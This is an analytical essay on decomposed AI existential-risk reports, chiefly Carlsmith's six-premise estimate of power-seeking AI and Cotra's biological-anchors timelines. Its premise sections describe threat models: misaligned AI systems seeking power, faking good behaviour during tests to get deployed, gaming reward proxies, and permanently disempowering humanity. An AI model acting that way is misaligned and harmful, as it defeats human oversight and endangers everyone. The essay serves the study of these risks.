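# Structured AI risk reports with premise-by-premise probabilities, compared with persuasive essays

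## What a decomposed risk report is and what it was meant to improve on

Much of the writing on whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could permanently ruin humanity's prospects consists of persuasive essays or decomposed reports. A persuasive essay argues for a conclusion without giving separate probabilities for the steps in the argument. A decomposed report sets out the argument as numbered premises, or as the inputs of a model, and gives a probability for each. Some of the most cited work in the field consists of essays. Decomposed reports are fewer and longer, and the foundation Open Philanthropy paid for many of them, partly so that outsiders could criticise the beliefs that guided its spending.

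Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) is a decomposed report. Carlsmith, who worked at Open Philanthropy, asks whether AI systems with objectives of their own might permanently take power from humans before 2070. He splits the worry into six premises. The first is that people will be able to build such systems, and the last is that losing power to them would be a catastrophe. He gives each premise a probability and arrives at about 5% overall. In May 2022 he added a note raising his estimate to more than 10%.

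The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) counts as a persuasive essay here because it gives no separate probabilities for the steps in its argument. In the comments on the forum post announcing his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2021), Carlsmith reconstructs those steps roughly like this: superintelligence will arrive eventually; a fast jump in capability is plausible; after a fast jump, one system would probably gain a decisive advantage over everyone else; getting such a system to want what humans want will be tricky; a system that wants something else will seek power; so doom is plausible. Carlsmith objects only that Bostrom attaches no numbers, which leaves Bostrom's implied probability of doom ambiguous. A reader who doubts the fast jump has no figure for how much of Bostrom's worry would remain without it.

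### Terms

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, stated as a probability. Carlsmith's credence that the relevant AI systems will be possible and affordable to build by 2070 is 65%. He says he based this number on his own forecast of AI progress, which draws on research at Open Philanthropy and on expert opinion. He didn't calculate it from data.

A conditional probability is the probability of a claim on the assumption that certain other claims are true. Carlsmith gives 80% to the premise that there will be strong incentives to build these systems, but only on the assumption that people can build them at all. Writing A for feasibility and B for incentives, the rule for combining the two is

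P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A) = 0.65 × 0.80 = 0.52,

where the vertical bar means "given". So Carlsmith thinks it slightly more likely than not that both hold. The 80% says nothing about worlds in which the systems turn out to be infeasible, and a reader who wants to replace it has to imagine first that the systems are feasible and only then ask about incentives.

Carlsmith uses the philosopher Toby Ord's definition of existential catastrophe, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction would qualify, and so would a permanent loss of control over the future with billions of people still alive. Ord deliberately leaves open how to measure potential, and Carlsmith discusses the problems this causes in a footnote. If potential depends only on which futures are possible in principle, then very good futures remain open even under a totalitarian regime, since the regime could choose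 them, however unlikely that is. If potential means the expected value of the future, then merely learning that the universe is smaller than people had thought could count as an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith doesn't resolve this and tells readers they can substitute their own definition.

### Worldview investigations

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). On 18 November 2025, it announced that it had changed its name to Coefficient Giving (Coefficient Giving, 2025). The 2021 report and the planning documents behind it use the old name.

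In April 2019, Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky (2019) described a new research function, tentatively called "worldview investigations", in *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019*. The foundation had recommended well over $100 million in grants in 2018, and AI risk was one of its main areas. Some of that spending depended on beliefs that many people would dispute. Karnofsky's example was the belief that transformative AI (roughly, AI with an impact on the scale of the industrial revolution) had a nontrivial chance of arriving by 2036. The new function would pick out such beliefs, examine the arguments for and against them, and produce resources that set out both sides. Karnofsky hoped this would make the foundation's views easier for outsiders to understand and criticise, and so raise the odds of "maximal critical scrutiny". He said it would be a major benefit if either the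 foundation or people who disagreed with it changed their minds.

Outside the foundation, Ben Garfinkel, a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had been voicing doubts about the standard arguments since a talk in 2018. *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020) reports his view that these arguments had received too little scrutiny given the money and careers they had influenced. Little had been written on the subject beyond Bostrom's book and Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays, and very few sceptical experts had written out, point by point, where they thought the mistakes were. Garfinkel found some of the newer arguments more plausible than the classic ones, but many of them amounted to a couple of recent blog posts, and he wouldn't have felt comfortable advocating millions of dollars of spending on that basis alone. Despite these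 criticisms of the published case, he supported expanding the field and thought work on AI was among the best ways to improve the long-term future.

The foundation's attempt to do better went slowly. After a year, Karnofsky, in *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020*, called the work "significantly more challenging than expected". The questions spanned several fields, and no single field's methods suited them. An analyst had to become familiar with several large literatures without becoming expert in any of them, collect feedback from experts, and keep deciding which sub-questions deserved thorough study. The closest thing to a finished public investigation was still a 2017 report on which beings deserve moral concern. The team dropped its other AI questions to focus on whether transformative AI might arrive within a couple of decades.

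Karnofsky's *Our Progress in 2020 and Plans for 2021* lists four results from 2020: Carlsmith's earlier report on how much computation would match the human brain, Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines, Tom Davidson's forecast of artificial general intelligence, and David Roodman's model of long-run economic growth. Carlsmith's 2021 report then examined what risks transformative AI might pose.

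Karnofsky did not ask for numbered premises with a probability on each in any of these annual reviews. He left the format open and even suggested recorded conversations as an alternative to written reports. He did expect "strong reasoning transparency" in the foundation's own write-ups.

### Reasoning transparency

That phrase had a definite meaning at Open Philanthropy, where Luke Muehlhauser (2017) had published guidance under the same title. He starts from the idea that readers of any analysis want to know how much it should change their minds. To judge that, they need to know such things as how the author did the research, what shortcuts and conflicts of interest were involved, how confident the author is in each substantive claim, and what could change the author's mind. Scientific papers handle some of this well, through methods sections and open data. Muehlhauser thinks they do badly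 on other parts, since many authors say little about how confident they are in their claims, or cite whole books without a page number.

Muehlhauser mainly advises analysts to open with a summary that links to the fuller argument, say which considerations matter most to their conclusions, and state how confident they are in their major claims and what supports them. His secondary tips are to quote the relevant passage, give page numbers, share data and code, archive sources in case links break, and publish notes of conversations with experts who agree to it. His extreme example is the 125 endnotes in GiveWell's review of a charity that distributes mosquito nets. He thinks that much effort isn't worthwhile for most analysts.

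Muehlhauser accepts words such as "plausible" or "likely" for side issues, but he wants numbers for the claims the conclusion depends on, with an explanation of where the numbers come from. Roodman's estimate of the chance of a very large solar storm, 0.70% per decade, came from a statistical model. Muehlhauser's own probabilities that various animals are conscious did not, and he told readers that he had little reason to think his judgements on the subject were well calibrated. He also ranked the animals on four factors in a table, but admitted that he hadn't scored the factors and combined them into a probability. He had started from intuitive probabilities, asked himself what seemed to be driving them, and filled in the table afterwards. This admission matters for every decomposed report, because readers can't tell from a table whether the components or the overall probability came first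 unless the author says so.

Giving a conditional probability for every premise of a complete argument goes well beyond what Muehlhauser recommends. Carlsmith lists it among the ways his approach differs from others in the literature.

*Limits to Legibility*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gently questions whether the underlying ideal is attainable, using the Go-playing program AlphaGo as an example. Part of the program searches through possible moves, and that part is easy to lay out as an argument because it is a sequence of board positions. The other part is a neural network, whose judgement of a position has no such sequence behind it. If expert judgement about AI is more like the network, a list of premises may leave out much of what an expert knows. This seems right, but it is also a reason to be wary of the expert, since a critic can't examine a judgement that nobody can write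 down.

### What the form keeps apart

A report like Carlsmith's is meant to separate the structure of an argument from the probabilities assigned to its premises, so that a reader can accept the list of premises and reject every number. Carlsmith encourages readers with different forecasts to put in their own figures, and says he mainly hopes to make debate productive, not to push a particular estimate. He gives numbers because he thinks they convey his best guesses better than a phrase like "significant risk". When Ben Pace commented that he struggled to think of any great insight that had come from this method, Carlsmith answered that his aim was humbler. He wanted to evaluate an existing argument that already attracted a lot of resources, in enough detail that people could disagree with particular parts of it. He concedes that his premises are too loosely worded for a prediction market.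 Two people who argue over one of them may therefore have different claims in mind.

The author's credences are also supposed to be separate from the funder's position. In his announcement, Carlsmith describes the draft as part of the worldview investigations project, but as a statement of his "personal (rough, unstable) views" and not of the foundation's "institutional views". Jason Schukraft, who works at the foundation, has also said that it has no house view on AI timelines or on the probability of doom. This is in some tension with the project's origin, since Karnofsky set it up to examine debatable views "we hold". Schukraft (2023) also wrote of a worldview that informs the foundation's AI grants when he announced the winners of a contest for essays that might shift its thinking on AI. Having such a worldview may be compatible with having no house view, because an organisation can act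 on the belief that a risk is large enough to matter without agreeing on a figure.

Even so, the separation is weaker than the notice suggests. Carlsmith worked for the funder, Open Philanthropy, and his 65% for feasibility draws on its research. He warns that someone who chooses to work on existential risk there and to write such a report is likely to have been worried already, as are most of the people he discusses it with. Readers also can't reconstruct all the reasoning behind a grant from a published report. In its *Update on How We're Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing*, Open Philanthropy rejected the goal of explaining its thinking so fully that outsiders could follow and criticise every decision.

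Finally, the report estimates the risk without recommending a response. Carlsmith says he isn't addressing what anyone could do to lower the risk, or how such work compares with work on other problems. One reader might accept his 5% and still think that money does more good elsewhere, while another might settle on 0.1%, the bottom of the range he considers reasonable, and find that alarming enough to act on. Karnofsky chose the questions to help the foundation decide which causes to fund, but others make that recommendation, in another document or in a grant.

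### Four tests of better scrutiny

Keeping these things separate is worthwhile only if it helps people find mistakes. Karnofsky's aims and Muehlhauser's advice suggest four tests, though neither put it this way.

1. Can readers locate the step they reject? A critic should be able to name the premise where they part company with the author, and ideally say what number they would put there. The form allows this without ensuring it. Rob Bensinger, the first person to comment on Carlsmith's draft, objected that being about 95% confident of no catastrophe was far too confident, and acknowledged that he was responding to the conclusion without drilling down on specific premises.
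2. Can readers get errors of fact or quotation corrected? This takes sources precise enough to check and an author willing to fix what turns out to be wrong. Page numbers matter more here than probabilities do.
3. Does the author revise? A public change of mind counts for more when the author says which step moved and why. Carlsmith's note of May 2022 gives a new overall figure and doesn't break the change down by premise.
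4. Do people who disagree converge? This is the benefit Karnofsky hoped for, and the hardest to read. Convergence might only mean that people have deferred to a well-known number. If they fail to converge, they may still have learned that their real dispute lies somewhere outside the premises.

Essays have to face the same tests, since an essayist can also be precise, accept corrections and change their mind. Differences in length and effort confound the comparison. Someone who spends months on a single argument will answer more objections and cite more sources than someone who writes a blog post, with or without probabilities, so a report could do well on several of these tests for reasons unrelated to decomposition. Carlsmith's report should therefore be compared with an essay of similar length and care. If Garfinkel was right about the literature in 2020, there were few of those besides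 Bostrom's book.

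## How the 2021 report on power-seeking AI builds its estimate

Readers can identify which premise they reject only if each premise has a definite meaning. Joseph Carlsmith states his six premises twice in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, in slightly different words, first in the introduction and again in the section on probabilities. He gives his credences with the second version, so the quotations below use that wording. The deadline for every premise is 2070, which he chose because he and many of his readers should expect to live to see whether the claims are true. He says a later date would raise his probabilities.

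### The systems in question

The argument concerns APS systems, meaning AI systems with advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans on some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. It may consist of many smaller systems, but together they should automate those tasks almost completely. Carlsmith deliberately set this bar lower than superintelligence because he wanted a condition that dangerous systems would have to meet, even if some systems that meet it aren't very threatening. A reader who pictures something close to superintelligence should probably give the first premise a lower probability than Carlsmith does, and some of the later premises higher ones.

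Agentic planning means making and carrying out plans, in pursuit of objectives, based on a model of the world. Carlsmith requires only that a system behave enough like a planner for people to predict its behavior by treating it as one, whatever its internal mechanism. AlphaGo counts, unlike a thermostat. A language model that writes a business plan on request doesn't count unless it produces the plan to advance its own objectives.

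A system has strategic awareness if its model of the world represents, with reasonable accuracy, the effects of gaining or keeping power. Such a system could predict about as well as a human what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from switching it off, and it would use those predictions in its plans. AlphaGo lacks strategic awareness because its model covers only the Go board. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which includes a table matching its own claims to Carlsmith's premises, lists the related claim that some systems will have situational awareness, meaning they will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or deployment. A system might have situational awareness without strategic awareness if, for example, it could recognise a test but had no idea what it could do with money.

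Carlsmith thinks unclear concepts of agency are one of the most likely ways the argument could mislead. Someone might use a weak sense of "planning" to argue that APS systems are likely, then shift to a stronger sense to argue that they will seek power.

### Feasibility and incentives

Premise 1 is that "it will become possible and financially feasible to build APS systems." Carlsmith gives it an unconditional probability of 65%. He spends little time on it, but lists a few other estimates. Ajeya Cotra's model gave transformative AI a probability of more than 65% by 2070. In April 2021, the median forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus was that the first artificial general intelligence would be publicly known by 2038. Depending on the question, experts surveyed in 2017 gave a median probability above 30% or above 50% that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than humans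 by 2066, but only 3% or 10% that all labour would be automated by then. Carlsmith puts little weight on these answers because they are so inconsistent. He could imagine going somewhat below 65%, but anything under 10% strikes him as "weirdly confident".

Carlsmith gives 80% probability to premise 2, that "there will be strong incentives to build APS systems", conditional on premise 1. He uses "incentives" broadly. If people want tables and the cheapest tables are made of flammable wood, he says there are incentives to make flammable tables, even if every buyer would prefer a fireproof one. APS systems could therefore arise because buyers want planning and strategic awareness, because the most efficient training methods produce these properties, or because they emerge as by-products in sophisticated systems. He gives most weight to usefulness, since running a company or a research programme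 seems to require choosing actions by their consequences in a complicated world.

The main reason for doubt is that AI might automate such work in some other way. Carlsmith thinks people have a poor record of predicting that AI will need the same capability a human uses for a given task. Self-driving cars, for instance, manage with little broad understanding of their surroundings. A group of specialised systems might also do most of the work, though this wouldn't necessarily make the premise false. In his example, four systems automate a chief executive's planning. One predicts earnings, another proposes plans, a third predicts whether human judges would call a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth hands out the sub-tasks. The combined system plans to maximise the company's earnings, even though none of its parts has that goal.

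### Alignment

Premise 3 is that APS systems "that would be practically PS-aligned if deployed" will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that are "at least superficially attractive to deploy anyway". Carlsmith gives this a 40% probability, assuming premises 1 and 2 are true.

Carlsmith calls behaviour misaligned when designers didn't intend it and it comes from a problem with the system's objectives. A trading program that loses money because it misjudged a share price is incompetent, but not misaligned. A system is fully PS-aligned (PS stands for power-seeking) if it would never seek power in a misaligned way on any physically possible input, and practically PS-aligned if it never does so on the inputs it will actually receive. Carlsmith expects full PS-alignment to be very difficult. His 40% estimate concerns practical PS-alignment, which designers might also achieve by limiting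 what a system can do or where they use it.

Carlsmith expects misaligned planners to seek power because power helps with almost any objective, an idea known as instrumental convergence. In an OpenAI experiment, teams of simulated agents playing hide-and-seek were rewarded only for hiding or finding, but learned to seize and lock the movable blocks and ramps. To the objection that plenty of intelligent humans don't seek much power, Carlsmith replies that for most people the effort isn't worth it. Most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque, even though few would devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company.

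Designers may struggle to prevent this for two reasons. First, they often train a system on a measurable stand-in for what they want. One system, rewarded for hitting green blocks along a boat race course, learned to circle and hit the same blocks repeatedly. Second, a system trained on a perfect measure may still learn the wrong objective. If a green arrow marks the exit in every training maze, the system may learn to look for green arrows instead of the exit. Carlsmith adds that APS systems may be too opaque to understand, may behave well during tests to get deployed, and may do damage that spreads before anyone can learn from the mistake.

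Carlsmith's estimate is only 40% because he thinks that selecting strongly against visible power-seeking in training could help a lot, and that fifty years is a long time to make progress. A system that fakes good behaviour would have to care about what happens after deployment, expect to gain from the deception, and escape detection by people who are looking for it. Companies also face lawsuits, regulation and danger to themselves if they release an unsafe system.

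This premise is awkward to argue about because it compares two difficulties. Someone could believe that alignment is extremely hard and still reject the premise because they expect misaligned systems to look too dangerous to release. Carlsmith also doesn't say how much harder "much harder" is, so two readers who expect the same future might assign the premise probabilities of 40% and 70%.

### Damage, disempowerment and catastrophe

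Premise 4 is that, once APS systems are in use, some of them will meet situations that lead them to seek power in "misaligned and high-impact ways". Carlsmith suggests more than $1 trillion of total damage, in 2021 dollars, as a guide to "high-impact". He gives the premise a 65% probability, assuming the first three are true.

Premise 4 doesn't follow automatically from premise 3. If engineers couldn't build planes that reliably stayed in the air, people would mostly stop flying. Carlsmith thinks AI may be different because misaligned systems could be extremely useful and appear to behave well. Many developers, some less cautious than others, would be deciding whether to deploy them, and each would bear only part of the cost of a disaster. A cautious company could also be at a disadvantage against its competitors. He leaves a 35% chance that the premise is false, because people may respond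 adequately to earlier and smaller failures, which he calls warning shots, because the systems' abilities and time horizons may be limited, and because there are strong incentives to avoid mistakes this expensive. For comparison, he puts the cost of Hurricane Katrina at about $160 billion, Chernobyl at about $770 billion and Covid-19 in the United States at about $16 trillion.

Premise 5 is that "some of this misaligned power-seeking will scale" until, across all systems combined, it permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity. Carlsmith gives this a 40% probability if the earlier premises hold. A trillion dollars of damage is about six Hurricane Katrinas, far short of losing control of the world. An AI system trying to take over might need computing power, money, factories or human workers, and its opponents would have their own AI systems. People have sometimes held back from dangerous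 or objectionable technologies, such as human cloning. But governments had decades of warning about climate change, and it is still getting worse. Carlsmith doesn't assume a sudden jump in capability or a single dominant system. Many competing systems could leave humans without power, much as chimpanzees lack power in a world that no single human rules.

Carlsmith gives premise 6, "This will constitute an existential catastrophe", a probability of 95%, again given all the earlier premises. The premise would be false if the AI systems that took over created a good future, perhaps because sufficiently intelligent minds converge on the right values. Carlsmith doubts that they would, but admits he hasn't thought about this premise very much. His concern is that humans should choose any transfer of power to AI deliberately, though he doesn't claim that they should always keep power over it.

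How well people notice and respond to danger affects whether misaligned systems look attractive (premise 3), whether they do great damage (premise 4) and whether the damage becomes permanent (premise 5). A reader who is more pessimistic than Carlsmith about human institutions will therefore have to change all three credences.

### Multiplying the credences

Since each credence assumes the premises before it, the product is the probability that all six hold:

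0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.0514, or about 5.1%.

The table shows the calculation premise by premise. The fourth column gives the probability that each premise is the first to fail, and the last column gives what the product would be if that premise were certain and the other credences stayed the same.

| Premise | Credence | Running product | First fails here | Product if certain |
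|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Feasibility | 65% | 65.0% | 35.0% | 7.9% |
| 2. Incentives | 80% | 52.0% | 13.0% | 6.4% |
| 3. Alignment difficulty | 40% | 20.8% | 31.2% | 12.8% |
| 4. High-impact failure | 65% | 13.5% | 7.3% | 7.9% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 5.4% | 8.1% | 12.8% |
| 6. Catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 0.3% | 5.4% |

Premises 1 and 3 remove about two-thirds of the probability, either because nobody can build APS systems by 2070 or because building aligned ones isn't much harder than building misaligned ones that are still attractive to deploy. Halving any one of the six credences halves the result, to 2.6%. Raising a single credence can't take the result above 12.8%, but moderate increases to several can. A more pessimistic reader who puts premises 3, 4 and 5 at 60%, 80% and 60% gets 14%.

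Carlsmith's sensitivity tests gave results from about 1% to about 40%. The six credences would have to average about 86% to reach 40%. His central estimate also moved between roughly 1% and 10%, depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. The 0.1% mentioned earlier comes from the 2021 draft, which gave a wider range.

The product leaves out catastrophes that don't satisfy every premise. A laboratory might lose control of a misaligned system before deciding to release it, or someone might build one out of scientific curiosity. Carlsmith would add "maybe" a percentage point or two for such cases. In his 2021 replies on the Effective Altruism Forum, he said premises 2 and 3 were the most likely to be false if the catastrophe happened anyway, and that he didn't think these exceptions made up more than about half of the risk. Half would be much more than a point or two, because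 exceptions equal to the six premises' 5.1% would bring the total to about 10%.

Carlsmith also says he tried to "hazily incorporate" broader doubts into his credences, such as his suspicion that detailed visions of the future tend to be wrong and his awareness that his friends and colleagues are unusually worried about AI. The reasons given beside the credences don't include these doubts, and he doesn't say how much they changed each number. A critic who answers every stated reason for the 40% on alignment may therefore not have addressed everything that influenced it.

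### The appendix

In an appendix to *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith restates the argument in three other ways because the number and framing of the premises might affect the estimate.

The shorter negative version has three premises: that APS systems will be feasible (65%), that building practically aligned systems will be much harder than building misaligned ones that are still attractive to deploy (35%), and that misaligned systems will disempower humans on a scale that amounts to existential catastrophe (20%). Their product is 4.6%, which he rounds to 5%. The alignment figure is 35% here instead of 40% because this version doesn't assume strong incentives, and he thinks fewer misaligned systems would be attractive enough to deploy without them.

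These figures imply another credence that Carlsmith doesn't state. Let x be his probability that alignment is the harder task when incentives are weak. Then

0.80 × 0.40 + 0.20 × x = 0.35,

so x is 15%. A reader can ask whether that sounds right.

The two versions are slightly inconsistent, though. Any future that satisfies all six original premises also satisfies these three, so the shorter argument can't be less probable than the longer one. Carlsmith's figures make it slightly less probable, at 4.6% against 5.1%. To be consistent with the six-premise version, the last figure in the shorter version would have to be at least 23%. The discrepancy is tiny compared with the instability he reports, and it isn't a reason to reject the estimate. But a reader can find it by multiplying the probabilities, which wouldn't be possible if he had only written that the risk was "significant".

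The positive versions give the chances that things go well. The shorter one uses 35%, 65% and 80%, and the one with six premises uses 35%, 20%, 60%, 35%, 60% and 5%. Both imply about a 95% chance of avoiding the catastrophe. Each figure is 100% minus its counterpart in the negative version, so the totals had to agree with those of the negative versions. The exercise can therefore only test whether Carlsmith still finds the numbers reasonable when they describe reasons for hope. He found the cross-checking somewhat helpful but doubted that it did much to reduce bias, because he was already used to the six premises. Asking separate groups to fill in the different versions would have been a stronger test.

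He also mentions the opposite approach of splitting the argument into many more premises to expose hidden assumptions. He thinks this might be valuable but doesn't attempt it.

### The revision of May 2022

In a note dated May 2022, Carlsmith puts his estimate at more than 10%. The note appears in the abstract, the introduction and the section on probabilities, but the report still gives the 2021 probabilities for the six premises, which multiply to 5.1%.

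The original numbers rule out some explanations. To push the product above 10% by changing only one premise, Carlsmith would have had to raise alignment difficulty or disempowerment from 40% to about 78%. Raising any one of the other four to 100% wouldn't be enough, and even certainty about both feasibility and incentives would give only 9.9%. In a later essay, Carlsmith discusses people who become more worried about AI risk each time a new model such as GPT-4 appears, and says this can make sense if they hadn't expected AI to improve so soon. If his own revision came from such a surprise, it must have changed more than how feasible APS systems seemed by 2070. It must also have changed his view of what would happen once they existed, or of the catastrophes outside the six premises.

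Many combinations of changes remain possible. Raising each of the first five credences by about a seventh of its value would take the product to 10%, and so would a large increase in the credence on alignment difficulty alone. These changes would have different implications for what people should work on, but the notes don't give enough detail to tell them apart.

The old and new figures may not measure the same thing. In the introduction, the note follows the estimate for scenarios in which all six premises are true. In the section on probabilities, Carlsmith calls the new figure his "overall probability" of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070, which could include catastrophes in which not all six premises are true. If so, he may have passed 10% largely by giving those cases more weight.

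He may well have privately revised his probabilities for the premises when he chose the new number, but the published ones support only the original 5%. A reader who wants to dispute the higher figure therefore has no premise-by-premise probabilities to examine.

### What events up to late 2026 can settle

With a deadline of 2070, events can prove some of the premises true early, but they can hardly prove any of them false yet.

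Feasibility is the easiest premise to check. In 2021 Carlsmith thought existing AI systems lacked agentic planning, strategic awareness or both. That description is out of date, because by October 2026 companies were selling AI agents that plan and carry out long tasks. It is harder to tell whether any system outperforms the best humans across a set of tasks that brings significant power, and automates those tasks almost completely. Hacking and software engineering look like the strongest candidates. People may disagree about whether current systems qualify, but Carlsmith's 65% probability of feasibility by 2070 now looks low.

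Changing only the timeline probability to 100% would be a mistake, however, because part of Carlsmith's optimism about alignment came from having fifty years to work on it. If APS systems arrive in the 2020s, researchers will have had far less time, so his 40% for alignment difficulty also needs to be reconsidered. The 7.9% in the table is calculated with that 40% unchanged.

Heavy spending on AI gives the incentives premise only limited support, because Carlsmith already assumed strong incentives to automate advanced work in general. Support for the premise depends on whether the money goes to systems that plan with an understanding of their strategic situation or to narrow tools that do the same jobs. The effort companies put into general-purpose agents is therefore better evidence than their total budgets, and it suggests the premise is true. This evidence isn't conclusive, since an agent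 can plan a software project without using any knowledge of how to gain or keep power.

The fourth premise's trillion-dollar threshold is a useful marker because damage greater than Chernobyl's would be hard to overlook, although it might be hard to attribute. No publicly known case of misaligned power-seeking had come close to the threshold by October 2026. Harm from people misusing AI, lost jobs, and a collapse in the value of AI companies wouldn't count. The threshold applies to total damage, so many smaller incidents could eventually add up to it.

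*my p doom is 17 42 here s why*, an undated post on the Effective Altruism Forum, refers to a recent spate of smaller failures in which people lost control of AI systems, and to a burst of interest among laboratories and officials in preventing more. Any failure in which a system was pursuing power because of its objectives would be a warning shot in Carlsmith's sense. Warning shots support premise 3, because they are evidence that alignment is difficult, but they make premises 4 and 5 less likely if they lead to better safeguards. The post puts the chance that developers could identify and stop a rogue superintelligence in time at only 30%, but its author is more optimistic about this than a year earlier because the risks now seem likelier to emerge gradually.

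## Other ways of separating an argument from its conclusion

Carlsmith's six-premise chain suits a conclusion that holds only if several other claims all hold. It is a poor fit for estimating when AI will arrive, because there are rival ways to make the estimate and only one of them needs to be roughly right. Between 2020 and 2023, researchers at Open Philanthropy used three other designs: a weighted set of rival estimates, a simulation, and a list of arguments for and against. AI developers have since added a structured case whose conclusion is stated in words rather than numbers. Critics can dispute specific parts of any of these designs, but only some designs let them work out how much a successful objection should change the conclusion.

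### The biological anchors

In her 2020 report on AI timelines, Ajeya Cotra asks when a developer could afford the computation needed to train a "transformative model", a single AI model that would amount to transformative AI once many copies were running. A 2022 summary by Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, divides her question into how much computation the training would take with 2020 methods and when anyone could pay for it. Cotra measures computation in arithmetic operations, or FLOP.

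Nobody could look up the first quantity, so Cotra estimated it using the human brain, which she took as proof that general intelligence is possible. She did this in six ways, which she calls anchors.

| Anchor | What training would take | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The computation a brain performs from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized neural network that gets feedback within about 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% or 20% |
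| Genome | Brain-like processing, with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | The same network, with feedback after up to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | The same network, with feedback after up to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% or 15% |
| Evolution | The computation of all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The horizon is roughly how much experience a system needs before anyone can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. A gambler at a slot machine sees the result of a bet at once, while the founder of a company may wait ten years to learn whether a decision worked. Cotra considers the horizon the largest source of uncertainty in the report.

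Some of the stranger-sounding anchors rest on simple arithmetic. In *Biological Anchors*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2022) reconstructs the evolution anchor as 10¹⁶ seconds, times 10²⁰ animals alive at any moment, times 10⁵ operations per animal per second, giving 10⁴¹ operations. The last figure assumes that every animal does only as much computation as a nematode worm. For the lifetime anchor, he multiplies a brain's 10¹⁵ operations per second by the 10⁹ seconds of growing up and gets 10²⁴. That is barely more computation than OpenAI used to train its 2020 language model, GPT-3. If it were enough, somebody should already have built human-level AI by accident, so Cotra adjusted this anchor upwards and gave it little weight.

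She combined the anchors in a weighted average. For each year, she took the probability that the training would be affordable if a given anchor were right, multiplied it by that anchor's weight, and added up the results. The weights come to 90%, and she kept the last 10% for the possibility that every anchor is far too low. In Carlsmith's chain of premises, halving one credence halves the result, but moving the evolution anchor's 10% to another anchor can't change Cotra's probability for any year by more than ten percentage points. Adding another anchor also doesn't lower the total the way adding another uncertain premise would.

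The table gives two weights for each of the short and long horizons because the summaries disagree. Epoch AI reports 15% for short and 20% for long, while Alexander reports the reverse. One of them presumably made a mistake, which a reader can notice only because Cotra gave the anchors numerical weights.

For the second half of the question she extrapolated three trends. She expected the most expensive training run to cost $1 billion in 2025 and the amount to double every two years after that, up to 1% of the largest economy's output. The price of computation would halve every two and a half years, and better algorithms would halve the amount needed every two to three years. Taking two and a half years for the algorithms, what a developer can afford grows each year by a factor of

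1.41 × 1.32 × 1.32 ≈ 2.5,

until the trends reach the limits she set. At that rate, a requirement ten times larger delays the date by only about two and a half years. Anchors that differ by a factor of a thousand can therefore give dates within a decade of each other, which makes the choice among them matter less than the spread in the table suggests.

The result was a probability of about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050. In *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), the post that released the report, she said her estimates were very much in flux and asked readers not to share the key graphs on social media.

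Cotra published the model's code and a spreadsheet, so critics could change nearly everything in it. Alexander changed the weights, cut the spending limit to 0.1% of output, lowered economic growth from 3% to 2%, slowed the fall in computing prices and sped up algorithmic progress. The median date moved from 2052 to about 2065, and he concluded that the changes didn't do much. But he made them all together, and faster algorithms bring the date forward while lower spending and slower price falls push it back, so the small overall shift is weak evidence of how much any one input matters.

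### Yudkowsky's objection

Changing those settings could not address the best-known criticism. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) argued that the anchors are irrelevant to when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. He thinks the date depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power a mind requires at a given level of knowledge. Only the available computing power is easy to graph, and he says a good forecast of it doesn't help because almost nothing is known about how much a mind requires.

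His historical example is the roboticist Hans Moravec, who estimated in 1988 that a brain performs 10¹³ operations per second and that supercomputers would match it by about 2010. They did so in 2008, without producing human-level AI.

Yudkowsky also tries to reduce the method to absurdity. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would conclude that AGI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and chips obviously use energy in very different ways. He argues that they also use computation in very different ways, and that comparing their computation only seems reasonable because people know so little about either.

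Yudkowsky's objection proves less than he claims. Computation has a track record of predicting what AI can do, and power consumption on its own doesn't. Epoch AI points out that many of the successful algorithms of the 2010s were decades old and became competitive only when researchers had more computing power. Experiments had also found regular gains from training models with more of it. This is a reason to count FLOP, but Yudkowsky's objection still has force against treating a brain's FLOP as the threshold AI has to reach.

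Yudkowsky also expects the errors to be mostly overestimates, because an estimate based on the most efficient method known today leaves out what researchers will learn later. In his essay, written as a dialogue, an imaginary Open Philanthropy replies that the model already includes algorithmic progress. Yudkowsky answers that researchers will switch to an approach that uses computation differently, rather than just make today's approach more efficient. Cotra could accept much of this. She regarded training one giant model as a brute-force route, so its date is something like an upper bound on when transformative AI arrives by any route. But she also saw reasons to treat that date as a lower bound, and settled on using it as her central estimate. Yudkowsky's argument is much stronger against the central estimate than against the upper bound.

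Yudkowsky also jokes that forecasters always put AI thirty years away, as Cotra's estimate of 2050 did in 2020. His imaginary opponent reasonably replies that the same method applied in earlier years would also have pointed to about 2050. If so, the predicted date isn't just getting later each year. Yudkowsky's character dismisses the reply without examining it.

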